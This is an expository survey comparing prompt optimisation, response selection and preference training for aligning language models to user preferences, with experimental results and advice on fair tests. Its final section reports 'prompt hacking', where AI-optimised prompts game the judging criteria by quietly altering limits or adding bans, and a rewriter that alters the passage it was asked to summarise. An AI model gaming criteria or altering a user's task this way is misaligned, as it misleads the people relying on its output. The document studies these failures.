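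None of these win rates involves RLHF. The RLHF-trained model appears only in charts of the average and variance of scores from a 2-billion-parameter reward model. Trivedi and colleagues describe the rewriter's average score as close to that of the RLHF-trained model. Neither GPT-4 nor a person compared the two sets of answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often anyone would prefer one to the other.

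The RLHF model may also have been weaker than it could have been, because Trivedi and colleagues took their training settings from a GPT-2 tutorial and did no further tuning. They reasonably call the experiments a proof of concept. Coming close to this RLHF model is therefore only weak evidence of coming close to RLHF at its best.

Trivedi and colleagues also didn't test their rewriters before PPO training. A language model that tidies up a prompt may improve the answer without having learned anything from preferences, as gpt-3.5-turbo did to a small extent in Cheng and colleagues' test. Some of the 30 points could therefore come from the tidying rather than the training.

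In the charts, the rewriter's scores vary less than those of either the frozen model or the RLHF model. Trivedi and colleagues count this as reliability, and also note that the answers are less diverse. The travel agent benefits from the consistency if she sends the first answer to the customer, but if she samples thirty and picks the best, similar answers give her less to choose from.

### GEPA and GRPO

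The most prominent claim that prompt optimisation can beat training comes from a comparison that did not use preference feedback. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares its prompt optimiser with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores groups of responses to the same prompt. Both methods learned from task scores, such as whether an answer was correct.

GEPA works as follows:

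1. It runs a prompt on three training examples and records the model's reasoning, its scores and written feedback on what went wrong.
2. A language model reads all of this and rewrites the prompt.
3. If the new prompt scores higher on the same three examples, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool.
4. GEPA picks the next prompt to improve from those that do best on at least one validation example. Prompts that lead on more examples have a higher chance of selection.
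5. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

Agrawal and colleagues tested both methods with Qwen3 8B, an open model, on six tasks. In HotpotQA, the system must find several Wikipedia articles to answer a question, and in HoVer it must do the same to check a claim. In PUPA, it must get help from an outside model without revealing personal data. IFBench tests how well it follows precise instructions, and the other two tasks are mathematics tests.

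| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA minus GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | +19.0 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | +13.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | +5.2 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | +2.7 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | +0.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | −6.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.8 | +5.9 |

GEPA's average lead of about 6 points comes almost entirely from the two Wikipedia tasks. On the other four, its average lead is less than one point, and GRPO clearly did better on AIME, a mathematics competition. Agrawal and colleagues ran each AIME problem five times, but the test has only 30 problems, so the result isn't strong evidence for GRPO either.

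GEPA received more information than GRPO on the Wikipedia tasks. Its written feedback listed the relevant articles that the system had not yet found, while GRPO received only a score. This can't explain the whole gap, because MIPROv2, an older prompt optimiser that relies on scores, also beat GRPO on HotpotQA and HoVer, by 12.0 and 8.7 points. MIPROv2 finished slightly behind GRPO on average because it did badly on AIME.

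GRPO may have learned very little on these tasks, since it improved on the original prompt by 1.0 point on HotpotQA and 3.3 on HoVer. Agrawal and colleagues gave it 24,000 *rollouts*, complete runs of the system on one example, but they note that other researchers have used up to hundreds of thousands. They also trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, a common way to save memory. To check whether this caused the gap, they trained all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer and found a similar gap.

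The headline figure of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. But there was no way to tell at that point that the search could stop, and the complete runs used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts, 3 to 13 times fewer than GRPO. On IFBench, GRPO also ended up slightly below the original prompt, so the 35x figure measures how quickly GEPA overtook training that hadn't helped.

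Whatever the size of these gaps, prompts had the advantage that they could be reused on another model. The prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial model, by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. GRPO's weight changes could not have been transferred between the two models in this way.

The comparison is only indirect evidence for someone with preference feedback. A program can calculate a score for each task, and for several of them it can also identify what was missing. A click on the better of two answers gives neither a score nor that explanation. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that GEPA could learn from explanations written by human graders, but they didn't test this.

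Later tests don't settle the matter. GEPA did much worse than DUEL-EVOLVE in Karlekar and colleagues' experiments, but those didn't include GRPO. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) reports the same GEPA and GRPO scores on four of the six tasks, but it takes them from Agrawal and colleagues, so they aren't a replication.

### One method for prompts, images and molecules

Feedback Descent applies the same pairwise procedure to prompts and to other outputs. A language model writes a new version, and an evaluator compares it with the best version so far, chooses one and explains why. The language model reads the explanations from every round before it writes another version.

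Lee and colleagues used this loop to improve prompts, pictures and drug-like molecules. The work on prompts is prompt optimisation, and improving the code for a single picture is response revision.

When optimising prompts, it did about as well as GEPA. Its average over the four tasks was 62.4 with Qwen3 8B, compared with 61.3 for GEPA and 51.1 for GRPO. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it scored 66.6 and GEPA scored 67.0. The comparisons between prompts came from software rather than people. A program checked which examples each prompt got right, and a language model described the kinds of input on which one prompt did better.

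For the pictures, a language model wrote code to draw subjects such as a unicorn or a city skyline in one of five styles. GPT-5-mini compared the drawings, and a preference counted only if it stayed the same when the order was reversed. After five rounds of revision, the revised drawings were compared with drawings the model had produced directly from the full criteria. When revision started from scratch, the revised drawings won every comparison in 19 of the 20 combinations of subject and style. When it started from the best direct drawings, they won every comparison in 13 of the 20 and at least half in the rest. The same criteria guided the revisions and decided the winner, so these results show that the loop can produce drawings that the judge prefers, but they don't show that people would like those drawings more.

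The molecule experiment has the most useful result for someone who has only pairwise choices. Lee and colleagues ran the search for six proteins with different amounts of feedback. Each molecule's score combined how tightly it should bind to the protein with how suitable it looks as a drug.

| Feedback | Average score |
|---|---|
| None, best of many independent attempts | 8.13 |
| Which molecule is better | 8.17 |
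| Which is better, with explanations from other comparisons | 7.81 |
| Which is better, with the correct explanation | 9.91 |

Making many attempts worked almost as well without knowing which molecule was better. That knowledge raised the score for three proteins and lowered it for the other three. The explanations improved the scores, but only when they matched the molecules.

However, the explanations were unusually informative. They included calculated chemical properties and comparisons with known compounds, far more than a customer or a travel agent would write. Results also seem to vary a lot between runs. When Lee and colleagues shuffled some of the explanations, shuffling a quarter of them gave lower scores on two of three proteins than shuffling half. So the experiment doesn't show that preferences without explanations are useless. APOHF improved its prompts using only preferences,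 by comparing existing candidates instead of asking a language model to invent the next one. But if the travel agent is going to have a model rewrite her answer, it would be worth adding a short reason, such as "no prices", when she clicks on the answer she prefers.

Lee and colleagues never used prompt optimisation and response revision on the same task, so their work can't show which makes better use of a preference. BPO, Align-Pro and GEPA can't show this either, and none of these four studies used the same human comparisons for both prompt search and response selection. Lin and colleagues came closest by using APOHF for both, but on different tasks and with different simulated users.

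### Why the trained model needs its own prompt

In the tests of DPO and RLHF, the trained model was given the original prompts, while the model it was compared with was given improved ones. This may be a natural way to compare prompting with training, but a company that had trained a model would be willing to improve its prompts too.

*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of prompt can affect a comparison between models. It ranked five models from 2024 on eight tasks, three public and five from the software company SAP, first with the same standard prompt for every model and then with instructions tuned separately for each.

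The two rankings agreed only weakly, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.23, so only about six in ten pairs of models kept their order. Agreement ranged from 0.95 on sorting requests to a digital assistant down to −0.40 on answering questions as a consultant, where most pairs swapped places. On a set of school mathematics problems, an open model with 8 billion parameters moved into first place. When the examples in the prompt were also tuned, on three of the tasks, average agreement was 0.36.

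Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimisation only once, so some of the changes may be due to chance, especially between models with similar scores. Tuning also made some models worse on some tasks. They compared different models rather than trained and untrained versions of the same model, and the best prompts for two such versions might be more alike.

BPO's rewriter improved both the original Vicuna models and the DPO-trained ones, and combining it with DPO beat DPO alone by about 10 points. A test that leaves out this combination understates how valuable training would be in use.

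### What a fair test would need

An experiment that compares the approaches must have every method learn from the same preferences. Prompt search compares prompts and training compares responses, but a single choice between two answers can provide data for both. Suppose the travel agent's colleagues compare two answers to the same customer's question, each written with a different standing instruction. A search algorithm can count their choice as a win for one instruction, and DPO or a reward model can treat it as a preference between two responses to the question.

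A fixed set of comparisons would put APOHF at a disadvantage, because it normally chooses which pair to show next. A second version of the test could therefore give each method the same number of comparisons and let it choose its own pairs. Any preferences used to adjust settings should count towards that number. If one method uses a stronger model, as BPO did with ChatGPT, the others should have access to it too.

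The methods should also use equal compute per answer. A fixed prompt adds only extra text for the model to read, a rewriter adds another model call, and best-of-n needs many responses. If one method can generate 15 responses to a question and choose among them, the others should be allowed to do the same. All of them could use the reward model trained on the shared comparisons to choose. Researchers should separately report the one-off compute used for training or searching.

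The test questions have to be new. Lin and colleagues tested response selection on the same ten questions that supplied the comparisons, so their results can't show whether it helps with other questions. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, 200 of the 732 questions came from the same four datasets as the training examples. BPO's lead over PPO on the 13B model was largest on those 200, at 18.5 points, but BPO was 4.8 points behind on Self-Instruct Eval. It would be best to include some questions from the same source as the training data and some from elsewhere, and report the results separately.

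People should make the final judgements, because changing the model used as the judge can change a result considerably. The win rates for BPO came from GPT-4 or Claude, and those for Align-Pro came from GPT-4. The DPO-trained 7B Vicuna was 20.4 points ahead of the original model with GPT-4 as the judge, but 10.8 points ahead with Claude. The raters should see the customer's original question, not the rewritten one, since a good answer to the rewritten question may not be what the customer wanted. They also shouldn't know which method produced which answer.

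A test that also tunes a prompt for the trained model needs four versions: the original model with the usual prompt, the original model with a tuned prompt, the trained model with the usual prompt, and the trained model with a prompt tuned for it. Comparing these would show how much training adds once the prompt is good, and how much a better prompt adds once the model is trained. Both the prompt search and the training involve chance, so each should be run several times and the comparisons should cover all the runs.

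The last requirement is enough comparisons. If one method's answers really win 55% of the time, the number needed to detect this is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5+0.84\sqrt{0.55\times 0.45}}{0.55-0.5}\right)^2\approx 780$$

The 1.96 keeps the chance of declaring a winner between two equal methods at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. At a 55% win rate, the two methods' win rates differ by 10 points, which isn't a tiny effect. Detecting a 60% win rate takes about 190 comparisons, but detecting a 52% win rate takes about 4,900.

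By this standard, the 732 questions in the BPO experiment were nearly enough to detect a 10-point difference but far too few to separate methods a point or two apart. With 100 questions, as in each Align-Pro comparison, a test would detect a 55% win rate only about one time in six. Ties increase the number of questions needed, from about 780 to about 860 if 9% of comparisons are ties, as between BPO and DPO.

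At a minute each, 780 comparisons would take 13 hours, and comparing every pair of the four versions would take 78 hours. A company with less time could compare only the original and trained models, each with its own tuned prompt, to find out whether training is worth doing once it has found a good prompt.

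## Which task settings favour which approach

Lin and colleagues recommend prompt search for people who use a model through an interface and have no answer key. They recommend response selection for providers, who can sample many answers but can't choose what their users type.

This doesn't help anyone who can optimise both prompts and responses. The travel agent can both change her standing instruction and sample thirty answers. Even the provider can put its own instruction before a customer's question. Which approach they should try first depends on how often the task comes up, how many comparisons they can collect, how long a customer will wait, and whether one wording suits every question.

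### Access, repetition and delay

Someone who can reach a model only through a text interface cannot train it on preferences. A company that owns the model can, if it has enough preference data. Training makes most sense when many people will use the result for a long time, because most of the cost comes only once. A good prompt is still worth looking for, since combining BPO with DPO beat DPO alone.

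Searching for a better prompt is worthwhile only if the prompt will be used again. If the agent needs a single text about Atlantic City for a brochure, she should work on that text directly. Customers' questions arrive every day, so she can use a better prompt for answering them repeatedly. Image prompts are a partial exception, since someone may search through prompts to get one picture and then keep the picture.

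A finished prompt adds almost no waiting time, because the model only has some extra text to read. *RLPE* (2026) takes advantage of this. It uses a trained "advisor" model that reads records of how another model handled a task and writes one prompt for the whole task. The advisor doesn't have to run again when questions come in, whereas a rewriter such as BPO has to run for each one.

Best-of-n may add only a short delay if a program ranks the responses, while revision takes longer because it works in rounds. If a person has to make 20 one-minute comparisons before the customer gets an answer, the customer waits 20 minutes, which is fine for a brochure but not for a live chat.

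### Do the prompts differ, or only the responses?

If access and time allow either approach, it helps to know where the variation in quality comes from. Suppose there are $N$ prompts with equal weight, and the responses to prompt $n$ have an average score of $\mu_n$ and a variance of $s_n^2$. The total variance is then the sum of two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score})=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N s_n^2}_{\text{among responses to the same prompt}}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N(\mu_n-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{between prompts}}$$

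Selection exploits the first part and prompt search exploits the second.

In the example with three possible answers, the original prompt and its two rewrites have average scores of 0.30, 0.55 and 0.35, so the variance between prompts is about 0.012. The variance among responses to the same prompt averages 0.128. The choice of prompt therefore accounts for only about 8% of the total variance, which leaves more room for improvement from selecting among responses. Switching to the best prompt raises the average score from 0.30 to 0.55, while picking the best of three answers to the original prompt raises it to 0.57.

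The split can mislead, though. In the Portuguese version of the example, where the best answer has a 0.01% chance under the original prompt, the two parts are 0.016 and 0.113, much as before. Yet the better prompt now scores 0.55, against 0.47 for the best of four answers to the original. Variance reflects differences between useless and mediocre answers just as it does those between mediocre and excellent ones. The agent should therefore also check that a small pool contains at least one answer close to what she wants.

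Preference feedback doesn't supply scores, so she would have to estimate them by fitting a Bradley-Terry-Luce model to her choices. A rougher check needs only the comparisons:

- *Two answers from the same prompt.* If she keeps finding no difference, selection has little to offer.
- *One answer from each of two prompts, over a range of questions.* In the example, a consistent rater who splits ties evenly would favour the better prompt over the original 68.5% of the time. With 30 comparisons, two equally good prompts will often split 60 to 40 by chance, so a result near 68% is worth following up and one near 55% tells her little.

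### Tasks that respond to prompt search

In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this split to explain why prompt optimisation works on some benchmarks and not on others. They trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to write system prompts, while a frozen copy of the same model answered the questions. A response scored 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise.

On IFBench, the instruction-following test, the scores rose steadily as the prompt writer trained. On AIME, the mathematics competition, they stayed flat. GEPA showed the same pattern. It raised IFBench accuracy from 35.0% to 39.1% but left AIME 2025 at about 47%. (Agrawal and colleagues had reported a gain of almost 5 points on AIME with a different Qwen model, so prompt search doesn't always fail there.)

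To find the cause, Gao and colleagues generated 16 system prompts for each benchmark and used each prompt to sample 128 responses per question. The differences between prompts were clearly larger than the noise among responses on IFBench, but the noise was larger on AIME. When they ran the optimisation on ten AIME questions, one at a time, it also helped most on the questions where the prompts differed most.

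The noise matters because a search never sees a prompt's true average, only an estimate from $M$ responses. The variance between these estimates is, on average,

$$\frac{N-1}{N^2}\sum_{n=1}^N\frac{s_n^2}{M}+\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N(\mu_n-\bar\mu)^2$$

The first term is noise and the second is the real difference between prompts. In the travel agent's example, with one response per prompt, the noise is 0.086, about seven times the real difference of 0.012. She would need eight responses per prompt to bring the noise below the real difference.

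Testing each prompt on more questions also reduces the noise, but it can remove the real difference between prompts. Suppose "use a numbered list" scores 0.8 on questions about what to see and 0.2 on questions about refunds, and "answer in one sentence" does the reverse. On either kind of question, the variance between the two prompts is 0.09. Over an equal mix, both prompts average 0.5, so the variance is zero. Gao and colleagues found a milder form of this on AIME, where adding questions made good prompts harder to tell from bad ones. On IFBench, a prompt that helped with one question tended to help with others, so the real differences did not shrink faster than the noise as questions were added.

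Their remedy is to train on only the few questions where prompts differ most. With just two AIME questions, the prompt writer found a system prompt that raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 47.0% to 54.0%, and accuracy also rose on three other competitions. But the gain depended heavily on the choice of questions. Training on another highly ranked pair led to 50.1%, and training on one single question led to 45.0%, worse than using no system prompt. With a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, the largest gain on AIME 2025 was 1.4 points. On IFBench, using fewer questions lowered accuracy, from 39.5% with all 64 to 35.4% with one.

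With preference feedback, the diagnosis is easier to use than the remedy. The measurements took 2,048 scored responses per question. A program can score that many mathematics answers, but a person can't realistically do so by hand. The analysis also covers only right-or-wrong scores. Still, the diagnosis gives a reason to start with prompt search when the same rule should improve nearly every answer, as with format, length or tone, and to expect less from prompt search when each question needs a different idea. Selecting among responses may do better on tasks like AIME if something can recognise a correct answer, but Gao and colleagues didn't test this.

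### What the feedback costs per question

Suppose the travel agent expects 1,000 questions. She could make 50 comparisons to find one prompt and use it for every question. If she instead selected each answer by hand through a knockout among 21 candidates, she would make 20 comparisons per question, or 20,000 in total. At a minute per comparison, finding the prompt would take 50 minutes and selecting the answers would take about 333 hours. Prompt search requires fewer comparisons if she has three or more questions.

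Fifty comparisons may be too few. In the examples that Lin and colleagues print, the search took between 10 and 120 rounds to reach its final prompt, and a simulated user made the choices. However, even 1,000 comparisons would be only one per question.

Selection takes more effort but gives better answers. In the three-answer example, the best of 21 responses to the original prompt is worth 0.95 on average, compared with 0.55 for one response to the better prompt. This improvement could justify 20 comparisons for a brochure that thousands of people will read.

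A scorer that works for every question removes most of the difference in how much feedback the two approaches need. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trains a small scoring layer on top of a frozen language model, then uses it to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, so no one has to compare those responses. Dwaracherla and colleagues' most efficient method used about 3,000 comparisons to train its scorer. That is three comparisons per question if the scorer is used on 1,000 questions, and 0.03 if it is used on 100,000. It would need fewer comparisons than selecting by hand after 150 questions.

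The provider would still have to generate several responses to each question, and the scorer works well only if new questions and users resemble those in its training data. A scorer suits a provider with many similar users, but it would suit the travel agent only if she could use preference data from other people.

### Learning one person's taste

Personalisation is difficult because each user supplies few comparisons, asks varied questions and expects quick answers. Two recent methods handle it differently.

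Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, steer a frozen model while it writes. A language model produces one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. At each step, T-POP takes the most likely next tokens and gives each candidate $v$ a score:

$$\text{score}(v)=\pi(v\,|\,\text{text so far})+\omega\,r(\text{text so far},v)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's own probability for the token, $r$ is a reward from a small network, and $\omega$ sets how much the reward counts. T-POP uses this score to write two responses to every question. For the first, it always chooses the token with the highest score. For the second, it adds a bonus for uncertainty to the score, like the one APOHF uses to choose its second prompt. The user clicks on the response she prefers, and the network retrains on all her choices so far. She makes only one comparison per question, and the network applies what it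 learns from one question to the next.

In the experiments, GPT-4o played a user who wanted answers to be creative, verbose, concise or uplifting. On one set of questions where the user wanted concise answers, Llama 3.1 8B without steering got an average score of 0.39 from a separate reward model. T-POP reached 0.56 after five choices, 0.63 after ten and 0.66 by the end. AMULET, which also steers the model but doesn't learn from choices, scored 0.67. Asking for concise answers in the prompt scored 0.44.

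T-POP's advantage over prompting was smaller when GPT-4o compared each method's answers with the unmodified model's. Averaged over three models and four tastes, T-POP won 94% of these comparisons and a prompt that stated the taste won 89%. For conciseness, both won about 88%, so a user who wants short answers might reasonably start by asking for them in the prompt.

When Qu and colleagues randomly reversed some of the simulated user's choices, T-POP tolerated moderate noise, scoring 0.649 with 30% of choices reversed and 0.656 with none. At a 50% reversal rate, the feedback contains no information about the user, yet T-POP still scored 0.610, far above the 0.451 of an untrained network. At 90%, it should have learned to do roughly the opposite of what the user wanted, but it still scored 0.493. Unless these runs were lucky, much of the improvement must come from something other than the user's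 preferences.

T-POP also needs the probabilities of possible next tokens throughout the response, which the travel agent can't get through her text interface. With responses limited to 128 tokens, T-POP took 23 seconds per question, about twice as long as AMULET. At 0.18 seconds per token, a 400-word answer would take over a minute and a half.

ID-TAP, the method in *Bridging Exploration and Persona* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text interface. It chooses from 400 *personas*, which are prompts that each describe a style of answering and are written by an LLM from the user's history. For every question, the user makes ten comparisons between answers from different personas.

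A network predicts which persona is best for the question, and that persona supplies one of the two answers. For the other, ID-TAP chooses the persona $p$ with the smallest value of

$$\frac{\hat\Delta(p)^2}{\tilde g(p)}$$

where $\hat\Delta(p)$ is how far $p$'s predicted score falls below the favourite's, and $\tilde g(p)$ estimates how much the user's choice would reduce uncertainty about the ranking. This tends to pick a persona that may be nearly as good as the favourite and whose result would be informative. Earlier questions help too, because the network keeps what it has learned, and ID-TAP starts with a share of the wins and losses from similar questions.

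In one version of the tests, an LLM judge with access to a reference answer played the user. Across seven benchmarks, ID-TAP's final answers beat ordinary ones 83.6% of the time. With the same personas and number of comparisons, the win rate was 79.3% with Double Thompson Sampling, which PDO uses, and 78.9% with APOHF's rule.

The other version scored answers by their word overlap with the reference. ID-TAP again did best, with an average overlap of 0.223 against 0.207 for the next best method. However, the simulated user chose between answers by applying the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula to these scores without rescaling them. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, an answer that scored 0.1 higher would win only 52.5% of comparisons. This feedback is so noisy that the first version is the better guide to how ID-TAP would work for a person with clear preferences.

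Nobody has compared T-POP and ID-TAP on the same test. In a live chat, the main difference is probably how many clicks each method needs. At ten comparisons per question, ID-TAP would need 10,000 comparisons for 1,000 questions, so it loses most of the saving that normally comes from reusing a prompt. But it can adapt when a user wants a creative collaborator for one question and a rigorous critic for the next. The travel agent could try it on a few important questions, but she wouldn't want to read twenty answers before replying to every customer.

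### Borrowing other people's preferences

A system learns more from a new user's choices if it already has a model of the kinds of taste people have. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) tested this in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* with simulated students. Each student asked 24 questions and, for each one, chose between answers from two of six tutor personas, such as a rigorous prover, a patient coach or a guide who asks questions back. The students arrived one after another, and the method, CODuel, began with no preference data.

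CODuel assumes that a student's score for persona $p$ on question $q$ is

$$u(p,q)=\theta_p+\theta_g\,g(p,q)$$

where $g(p,q)$ is another model's estimate of how well the persona suits the question. There are only seven weights to learn, one for each persona and one for how far the student's choices follow $g$. After each session, CODuel updates its estimate of how these weights vary between students. A new student starts from that estimate instead of from nothing, and every click moves the weights towards her own taste. CODuel also checks whether this shared knowledge predicted previous students' choices better than learning from each student alone, and stops using it if it didn't.

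Puech and colleagues measured how much avoidable regret each method removed. Some regret is unavoidable here, because the second answer has to come from a different persona and so usually falls short of the best. Showing random pairs scores 0, and always showing the best two personas scores 100. These are the results for three groups of 350 new students:

| Method | New profiles | Combined traits | Combined traits and quirks |
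|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair for every student | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| CODuel without other students' data | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Best rival method | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best fixed pair for each student, chosen in hindsight | 76 | 66 | 68 |
| Best weights for each student, chosen in hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

Other students' data helped more as it accumulated. CODuel had 14% to 16% less avoidable regret than the version without sharing over the first quarter of the students, and 27% to 31% less over the last quarter. Sharing can also make results worse. Two rival methods that assume students cluster around a single average scored 23 on the new profiles, worse than learning from each student alone. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, CODuel without its check had 13% more avoidable regret than learning separately. With the check, it had about the same regret as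 learning separately.

The two rows chosen in hindsight also suggest that, in this benchmark, adapting the prompt to the student matters more than adapting it to each question. Keeping the same two personas for a student throughout would remove about two thirds to three quarters of the avoidable regret, and adapting to each question would add only 9 to 15 points. One standing instruction per student would therefore give most of the benefit, and ID-TAP's ten comparisons per question would be hard to justify here.

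An LLM made the students' choices. It agreed with two of the authors on 74% and 73% of 204 comparisons, and the two authors agreed with each other on 70%, so it was a reasonable substitute for their judgement. But the authors were also guessing what a described student would prefer. Real students may have less predictable tastes, and they may not learn the most from the tutor they like best.

### Conversations with several turns

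All of these methods compare two answers by which is better now, but in a long conversation an answer's value also depends on what happens later. For example, a customer might ask for a weekend in Lisbon and mention in her third message that she uses a wheelchair. A rater may initially prefer a full itinerary, even though a short question about her needs would have led to a better trip. Response selection would favour the itinerary unless the rater could see the rest of the conversation. An instruction in the prompt to ask about needs before making plans could improve every conversation.

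Lin, Lubis and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models*, optimise a prompt in this way. Their method, RPO, works in rounds:

1. The model holds ten conversations with real or simulated users.
2. A person or another LLM comments on every turn. If an LLM does this, it predicts how the user will feel next and whether the conversation will succeed, then suggests an improvement.
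3. An LLM reads the comments, along with the prompts and comments from earlier rounds, and writes two new prompts.
4. RPO tries both in new conversations and keeps the one that scores better.

In one experiment, users asked for a database query but revealed their requirements a little at a time. RPO raised the share of correct queries, averaged over five models, from 33.3% with the original prompt to 47.7%. The share was 74.3% when users gave all the requirements at once, so RPO recovered about a third of the loss caused by revealing them gradually. With feedback only at the end of each conversation, the share rose to just 38.8%, which suggests that comments on individual turns help the rewriter find the mistake.

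BPO, the rewriter built from preferences between single responses, lowered accuracy to 27.2%, so a rewriter that improves individual answers may not improve conversations. Lin, Lubis and colleagues attribute the drop to BPO's training on single-turn tasks and its reliance on a Llama model.

RPO uses written comments, and the choice between its two new prompts in this experiment depended on measured accuracy. A version for preference feedback could show people two whole conversations with the same customer and ask which went better. They would read far more for each choice, and a single choice wouldn't show which turn made the difference. As with Feedback Descent's molecules, a short written reason might help more than extra choices.

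### A first choice for each setting

| Setting | First choice | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One important answer, with time to compare | Response selection, or revision if every answer has the same fault | A better prompt would have no further use | Moderate, from simulated users and LLM judges |
| Text access only, and many questions that need the same format or style | Prompt search | A few dozen comparisons can improve every answer | Moderate, from simulated users and scored tasks |
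| Many questions that need different instructions | A prompt rewriter, or a choice of personas | Good prompts for different questions cancel out on average | Moderate for the problem, weaker for the remedies |
| Answers to the same prompt vary widely, and thousands of comparisons are available | Response selection with a shared scorer | New questions need no new comparisons | Moderate, from simulated users |
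| Access to weights, thousands of comparisons and heavy use | Preference training, along with a better prompt | Most of the cost comes once, and the gains can add up | Moderate, from small models and LLM judges |
| A new user who can describe what she wants | An instruction written by hand | It needs no comparisons and often works nearly as well | Moderate, from simple tastes and an LLM judge |
| A new user who can't describe it, on a service with many earlier users | A choice of personas, using other users' preferences | A few clicks go further with a good starting estimate | Weak, from simulated students in one benchmark |
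| Conversations in which needs emerge gradually | Prompt revision based on whole conversations | The best answer now may lead to a worse result later | Weak for preference feedback, since the test used written comments |

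## How each approach fails and how the failure shows

An approach can suit its setting and still produce answers nobody wanted. All of these methods improve a measure, such as an LLM judge's verdict or a reward model's score, and that measure often looks good while the answers get worse. Signs of failure tend to appear instead in the wording of the prompt or in how people react to answers to new questions.

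### Prompts that game the criteria

The method described in *PrefPO* needs only a starting prompt and a written description of a good output. It uses one LLM as a *discriminator*, which compares outputs, and another as an *optimiser*, which rewrites prompts:

1. A program draws two prompts at random from a pool and runs the frozen model with each. If the pool holds only one prompt, another LLM first writes a variant of it.
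2. The discriminator reads the two outputs and the criteria, chooses the better output and explains its choice. It never sees the prompts.
3. The optimiser uses this explanation to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool.
4. After 15 rounds, the program picks a prompt by testing the candidates.

One test used 148 requests with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. GPT-4o had failed each request at least once in 20 tries. The methods improved each request separately, and GPT-5 was both the discriminator and the optimiser. GPT-4o passed all 20 tries on 82.4% of the requests with PrefPO's prompts and on 84.5% with prompts from TextGrad, which repeatedly revises one prompt using an LLM's criticism. The difference is well within the margin of error.

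Some of these prompts passed by changing the task. When a request asked for at least 50 sentences, TextGrad's prompt asked for exactly 65. Other prompts cut a 300-word limit to 200 or banned words that the user had never mentioned. A stricter limit leaves a margin for a model that counts badly, so the output passes more often. But if the travel agent asks for up to 300 words and the model writes only 200, the answer may leave out the nightclubs. The discriminator can't detect the changed limit because it receives only the output and the original criteria, which a 190-word answer satisfies.

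*PrefPO* uses the term *prompt hacking* for prompts that game the criteria they are meant to satisfy. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, flagged it in 85.8% of TextGrad's prompts and 37.2% of PrefPO's. It also flagged 12.8% of the original requests, and these flags must be wrong because the original requests set the criteria. If GPT-4.1 wrongly flags rewritten prompts at the same rate and misses no real cases, the corrected figures are about 84% and 28%. No people checked these verdicts. It is also hard to separate gaming from sensible caution, since a careful engineer might ask for 65 sentences to be sure of getting 50.

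Length is an easier sign to spot. TextGrad's prompts were on average 14.7 times as long as the originals, and PrefPO's were 4.7 times as long. For one request, TextGrad's prompt was 4,002 characters long and PrefPO's was 350, and GPT-4o passed every try with either prompt. Repetition, measured as the share of three-word sequences that recur, rose by 12 percentage points with TextGrad and 4 with PrefPO. On a separate set of reasoning tasks, *PrefPO* reports 34% repetitive text in MIPROv2's prompts and 1.4% in its own. MIPROv2 puts worked examples in its prompts, which may account for some of the repetition, so a repetitive prompt isn't always a bad one.

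Long prompts are harder to maintain, and human ratings seemed to reflect this. Sixteen researchers and engineers at Distyl AI, the company behind PrefPO, rated a sample of prompts for readability, clarity of specification and ease of maintenance. PrefPO's prompts averaged 3.5 out of 6 and TextGrad's averaged 2.6, but agreement among the raters was very low.

*PrefPO* suggests two possible explanations for the lower rate of gaming: pairwise comparisons may be easier to make consistently than scores, leading to more cautious edits, and rewriting only the loser may prevent changes from piling up in one prompt. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because PrefPO and TextGrad differ in both respects. A version that told the optimiser to make minimal changes had a somewhat lower rate of gaming (31%), and its prompts were only 2.2 times as long as the originals, but it also passed fewer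 requests (75.7%).

The most direct check is to list every limit, ban and requirement in the new prompt and mark those that weren't in the original. The travel agent can do this in a few minutes for one standing instruction. She should also compare some answers for qualities the criteria leave out, such as whether they mention what customers usually ask about.

A discriminator can also fail because it can't recognise the right answer. On a task that asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, giving PrefPO more examples improved its prompts when the examples included correct answers, but accuracy stayed flat when they didn't. *PrefPO* attributes this to the discriminator's unreliable choices. If extra data makes no difference, it is worth testing the discriminator on pairs where the better answer is already known.

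### Rewriters that change the question

A prompt rewriter such as BPO makes a new edit for every request, so nobody can inspect all its edits in advance. Cheng and colleagues report one kind of error in which the user asks for a summary of a passage and BPO rewrites the passage itself. The frozen model may then produce an excellent summary of the altered passage instead of the original.

BPO receives the instruction and the passage as one piece of text and was trained to produce improved versions of its input, so nothing forces it to leave the passage unchanged. Its training data may not have discouraged changes to the passage either, because Cheng and colleagues didn't test the rewritten prompts.

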